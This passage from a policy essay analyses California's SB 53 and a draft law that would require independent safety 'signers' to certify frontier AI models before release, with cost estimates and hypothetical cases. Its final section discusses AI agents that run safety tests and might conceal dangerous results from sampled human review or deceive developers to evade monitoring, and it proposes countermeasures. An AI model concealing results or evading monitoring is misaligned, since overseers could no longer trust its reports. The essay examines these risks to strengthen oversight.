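Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. That is about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying a new model would cost the company only part of this, because customers would keep paying for the older ones. Suppose the new model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, and the company would keep 40 per cent of the extra money after the cost of serving customers. A week's delay would then cost it about $26 million in profit. Both percentages are assumptions. (Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but a week's delay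 wouldn't change most of its other costs.)

The Boeing calculation counted only interest, because an airline that gets its aircraft a week late still pays for it. An AI company delayed by a week mostly loses that week's extra sales permanently.

| Extra revenue from the new model | Profit lost in a week's delay | Length of delay that costs $1 million | Detection rate at which the draft's largest fine, $680 million, cancels the gain |
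|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.2 million | 32 hours | 0.8% |
| 5% | $26 million | 6.4 hours | 3.8% |
| 10% | $52 million | 3.2 hours | 7.7% |

SB 53's maximum fine is smaller than the gain in every row, even if the Attorney General catches every violation. The fine would exceed the gain only if the new model raised revenue by less than about 0.2 per cent. The state could charge several violations, but the maximum for three would be only $3 million. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025), which would exceed the gain only in the top row.

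The $680 million is a maximum, and a court might set the fine much lower. But the certificate also makes a violation easier to detect, because anyone can see that a model is on sale and the regulator knows whether it has two certificates.

Pressure on a signer is harder to detect. The draft's maximum fine for it would be $68 million, so if the regulator caught one case in ten, the expected penalty would be $6.8 million. That is more than the gain in the top row but well below the gains in the other two. To counter pressure, the draft therefore relies more on fining managers personally and on having a second signer whom the developer did not choose.

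### Managers overrule a signer

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a model's safeguards will block at least 99 per cent of requests for help in attacking power grids. On Monday, three days before launch, the final test shows that they block 92 per cent. A safety tester refuses to approve the assessment, but her managers decide to release the model anyway and repair the safeguards the following week.

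Under current California law, the tester's refusal does not bind the company. Releasing the model would violate the company's framework, so SB 53 would protect her if she reported it to the Attorney General. He would have three days to read and understand her report and persuade a judge to stop the launch. If the launch went ahead, he could sue for up to $1 million, which is less than the company would lose by waiting until Friday.

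Under the draft, a signer who refused would report to the regulator by Tuesday, and the release would be unlawful without her certificate. Her managers couldn't ask a more agreeable colleague to sign instead. They would probably spend the week repairing the safeguards, and she would certify the model once it passed. The company would lose about $26 million, but the model would reach the public with working safeguards.

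The draft would give the signer less power if the framework contained no 99 per cent limit. She would have to certify an honest assessment that reported the 92 per cent figure. She could then object, which would delay the release by ten business days and bring the figure to the attention of the directors and the regulator. The directors could still release the model, but they would have to sign a document explaining why 92 per cent was good enough.

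### A signer loses her job for talking to an evaluator

Suppose a developer hires an outside evaluator to examine a model before release. A signer notices that the company's file leaves out two failed tests, and she tells the evaluator. The company fires her for disclosing confidential information.

SB 53 wouldn't protect that disclosure. She would need to show that she had also told one of the recipients the act lists, such as her manager or the Attorney General, and that this contributed to her dismissal. If she could, a judge could order the company to reinstate her temporarily, and would have to consider whether denying the order would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that the act does not specify permanent remedies or damages. The state also couldn't fine the company for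 retaliation, because the $1 million penalty covers only missing or false documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow its own safety framework.

Under the draft, she would be free to tell the evaluator, and the company couldn't fire her without the regulator's consent. To get that consent, it would have to show what she disclosed and which rule she broke. If she had also sent the evaluator the security design of the company's servers, which the evaluator didn't need, the regulator might well agree that this was serious misconduct. A private hearing would be fairer to the company too, since it could prove a real leak without publishing the details.

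OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 show the limits of protecting so few people. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR but did not hold a post like this, and the draft would not have protected him or his two colleagues. A legislature could extend the ban on dismissal to anyone whom a developer assigns to work with an evaluator. That would cover Korbak's job, but probably not his colleagues' jobs.

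The three researchers also feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, ABC News reported. A signer depends on colleagues to tell her about missing tests, so her own job security won't help much if they are afraid to talk to her.

### A signer blocks a safe model

Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test about growing dangerous viruses. A new model answers 64 of the 100 questions correctly, and the signer refuses to certify it. But 20 of its correct answers are facts found in textbooks. It gets only 44 of the other 80 questions right, or 55 per cent. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form, so the refusal is a mistake.

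Under current law, if a safety engineer wrongly objected to a model's release, her managers could overrule her the same afternoon. The model would go out on time and nobody would lose anything.

Under the draft, the company would ask for an independent expert, who would remove the textbook questions and find that the model had passed. If the review took the full ten business days, the company would lose about $52 million on the same assumptions as before, and customers would get the model two weeks late.

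An error of this size is acceptable if the other refusals prevent enough harm. SB 53 treats $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic, and preventing one such event would cover the cost of about 19 mistaken two-week delays. On these figures, the veto is worth having if at least one refusal in 20 prevents a billion-dollar disaster. That rate would be hard to reach, because most models with weak safeguards would probably not cause one. Counting customers' losses would raise the required rate, and counting deaths would lower it. Nobody knows how often a signer's refusal would prevent a disaster, which is a strong reason to keep the veto narrow and the expert's deadline short.

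### Whether signers would be accountable

In a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026, OpenAI argued that governments should decide the pace of AI development through democratic processes, and that no single lab, company or interest group should. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses the blueprint line by line. The same argument would be a good objection to letting an employee block any model she distrusted, since she is also unelected.

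The objection that a signer will be too cautious is weaker against the draft, because she can block a model only for failing to meet a written requirement, and an expert can overrule her. The regulator can also remove her if experts keep doing so. She will still tend to be too cautious, because people will blame her much more for a disaster than for a delay. The directors have the opposite bias, because their company loses money every day it waits. The draft gives each side some power to correct the other.

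A more basic objection is that it is too early for rules like this. Ziosi and her co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warn that acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies. They prefer to let companies design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while governments check it. The draft fits most of this approach because it enforces the company's own framework. Refusals, and experts' findings about them, would also provide new evidence on how well companies test their models.

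### Secrets, compliant signers and companies that leave

OpenAI said of its October dismissals that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, because details of a model's weaknesses can help an attacker. SB 53 already gives such information some protection by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. The only recipients the draft adds are evaluators whom the company has hired or the regulator has approved. The signers would add little risk, since a company's own testers already have the same access. Outside evaluators are the bigger risk, because each is another organisation that a rival or a foreign government could hack.

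A developer could also appoint signers who never refuse a certificate. ARI faced the same problem with private verifiers, the outside firms that would check whether developers follow their frameworks. In the last stage of its plan, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Following this plan, the draft has the developer choose one signer and the regulator choose the other. The regulator's signer may still grow close to colleagues she sees every day, so the regulator should look closely at any signer who has never refused a certificate.

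A company would gain little by moving staff out of California, because a state can regulate what a company sells to its residents wherever its staff work. The rule on use inside the company would be easier to escape by moving. Federal law is a greater threat. In September 2026, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, and the draft protected role would too. Khan warns that Congress could override state laws years before a federal system is ready to replace them.

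### Whether another approach would work better

The closest proposal to the draft is the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, which California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026 with the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, and whistleblowers would get stronger protection. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also make clear that incidents like the Hugging Face attack count as critical safety incidents, which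 is uncertain under SB 53.

A state-assigned evaluator is better protected than any employee because the company can't fire her. But a signer knows the company's work from the inside, and under the draft she can stop a release herself, whereas the emergency powers in AB 1 belong to the Office. The two ideas would combine well. The state's evaluator could be the second signer, and the law could require her certificate before release.

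ARI also wants every developer to name an officer responsible for its framework, and would halt a release while anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. But it relies on government examiners for independence. It would also let senior officials halt a model immediately, with an order that lapses after 72 hours unless they have asked a court to extend it.

State legislators have mostly favoured outside evaluators. In 2026 Illinois passed the first state law requiring outside safety auditors, according to Capitol Releases, and the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois safety laws have since called for an agreement between AI companies that third parties would verify. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs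 legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Outside evaluators depend less on a single employer, but they may not know which experiments are missing from the file. ARI thinks that no healthy market for them exists yet. People who could do this work also move between outside organisations and AI companies. One of the Carnegie report's co-authors now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

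Labs disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a federal agency would evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it, and the company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed. A later bill from Anthropic would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, and would in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model. A bipartisan bill from Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

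A well-staffed agency that could block releases would probably protect the public better than two employees could. Khan counts only about five frontier labs, so the staffing problem should be much smaller than the FAA's. But the agency would still need honest test records, which the signers could certify, and published criteria. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on unspecified grounds, leaving companies unable to know what would satisfy it.

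Liability could also make companies more careful. OpenAI's blueprint accepts liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules, though Khan notes that it states this as a single principle. The Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care. Either kind of liability can cover dangers that nobody thought to test for, which a signer's certificate cannot. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and a lawsuit comes only after people have been hurt. A signed certificate would make a later lawsuit easier by showing what the company knew on the day it released the model.

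### When AI agents do the testing

AI agents do a growing share of safety testing, so a signer may have to certify thousands of results that no person has read. If she checks a random sample of 299 results and finds no mistakes, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the results are wrong. The same sample size works whether the agents ran 5,000 tests or 500,000. At ten minutes per result, the sample would take her about 50 hours, which fits within the 20 business days the draft gives her.

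Sampling works much less well against deliberate concealment. If an agent hid ten dangerous results among 100,000, a sample of 299 would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including one of them. SB 53 already treats a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring as a possible critical safety incident. The draft could reduce this risk by forbidding developers to let a model, or close copies of it, run or grade that model's safety tests. The signer could also insert known failures into the records and check whether the agents report them.

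ARI would require developers to tell the government every quarter how far they have automated their AI research and how humans oversee it, and to report major changes within four business days. A regulator with this information could require larger samples or more signers as agents took over more of the testing. It could also reject certificates from a developer whose signers no longer had time to understand what they were signing.
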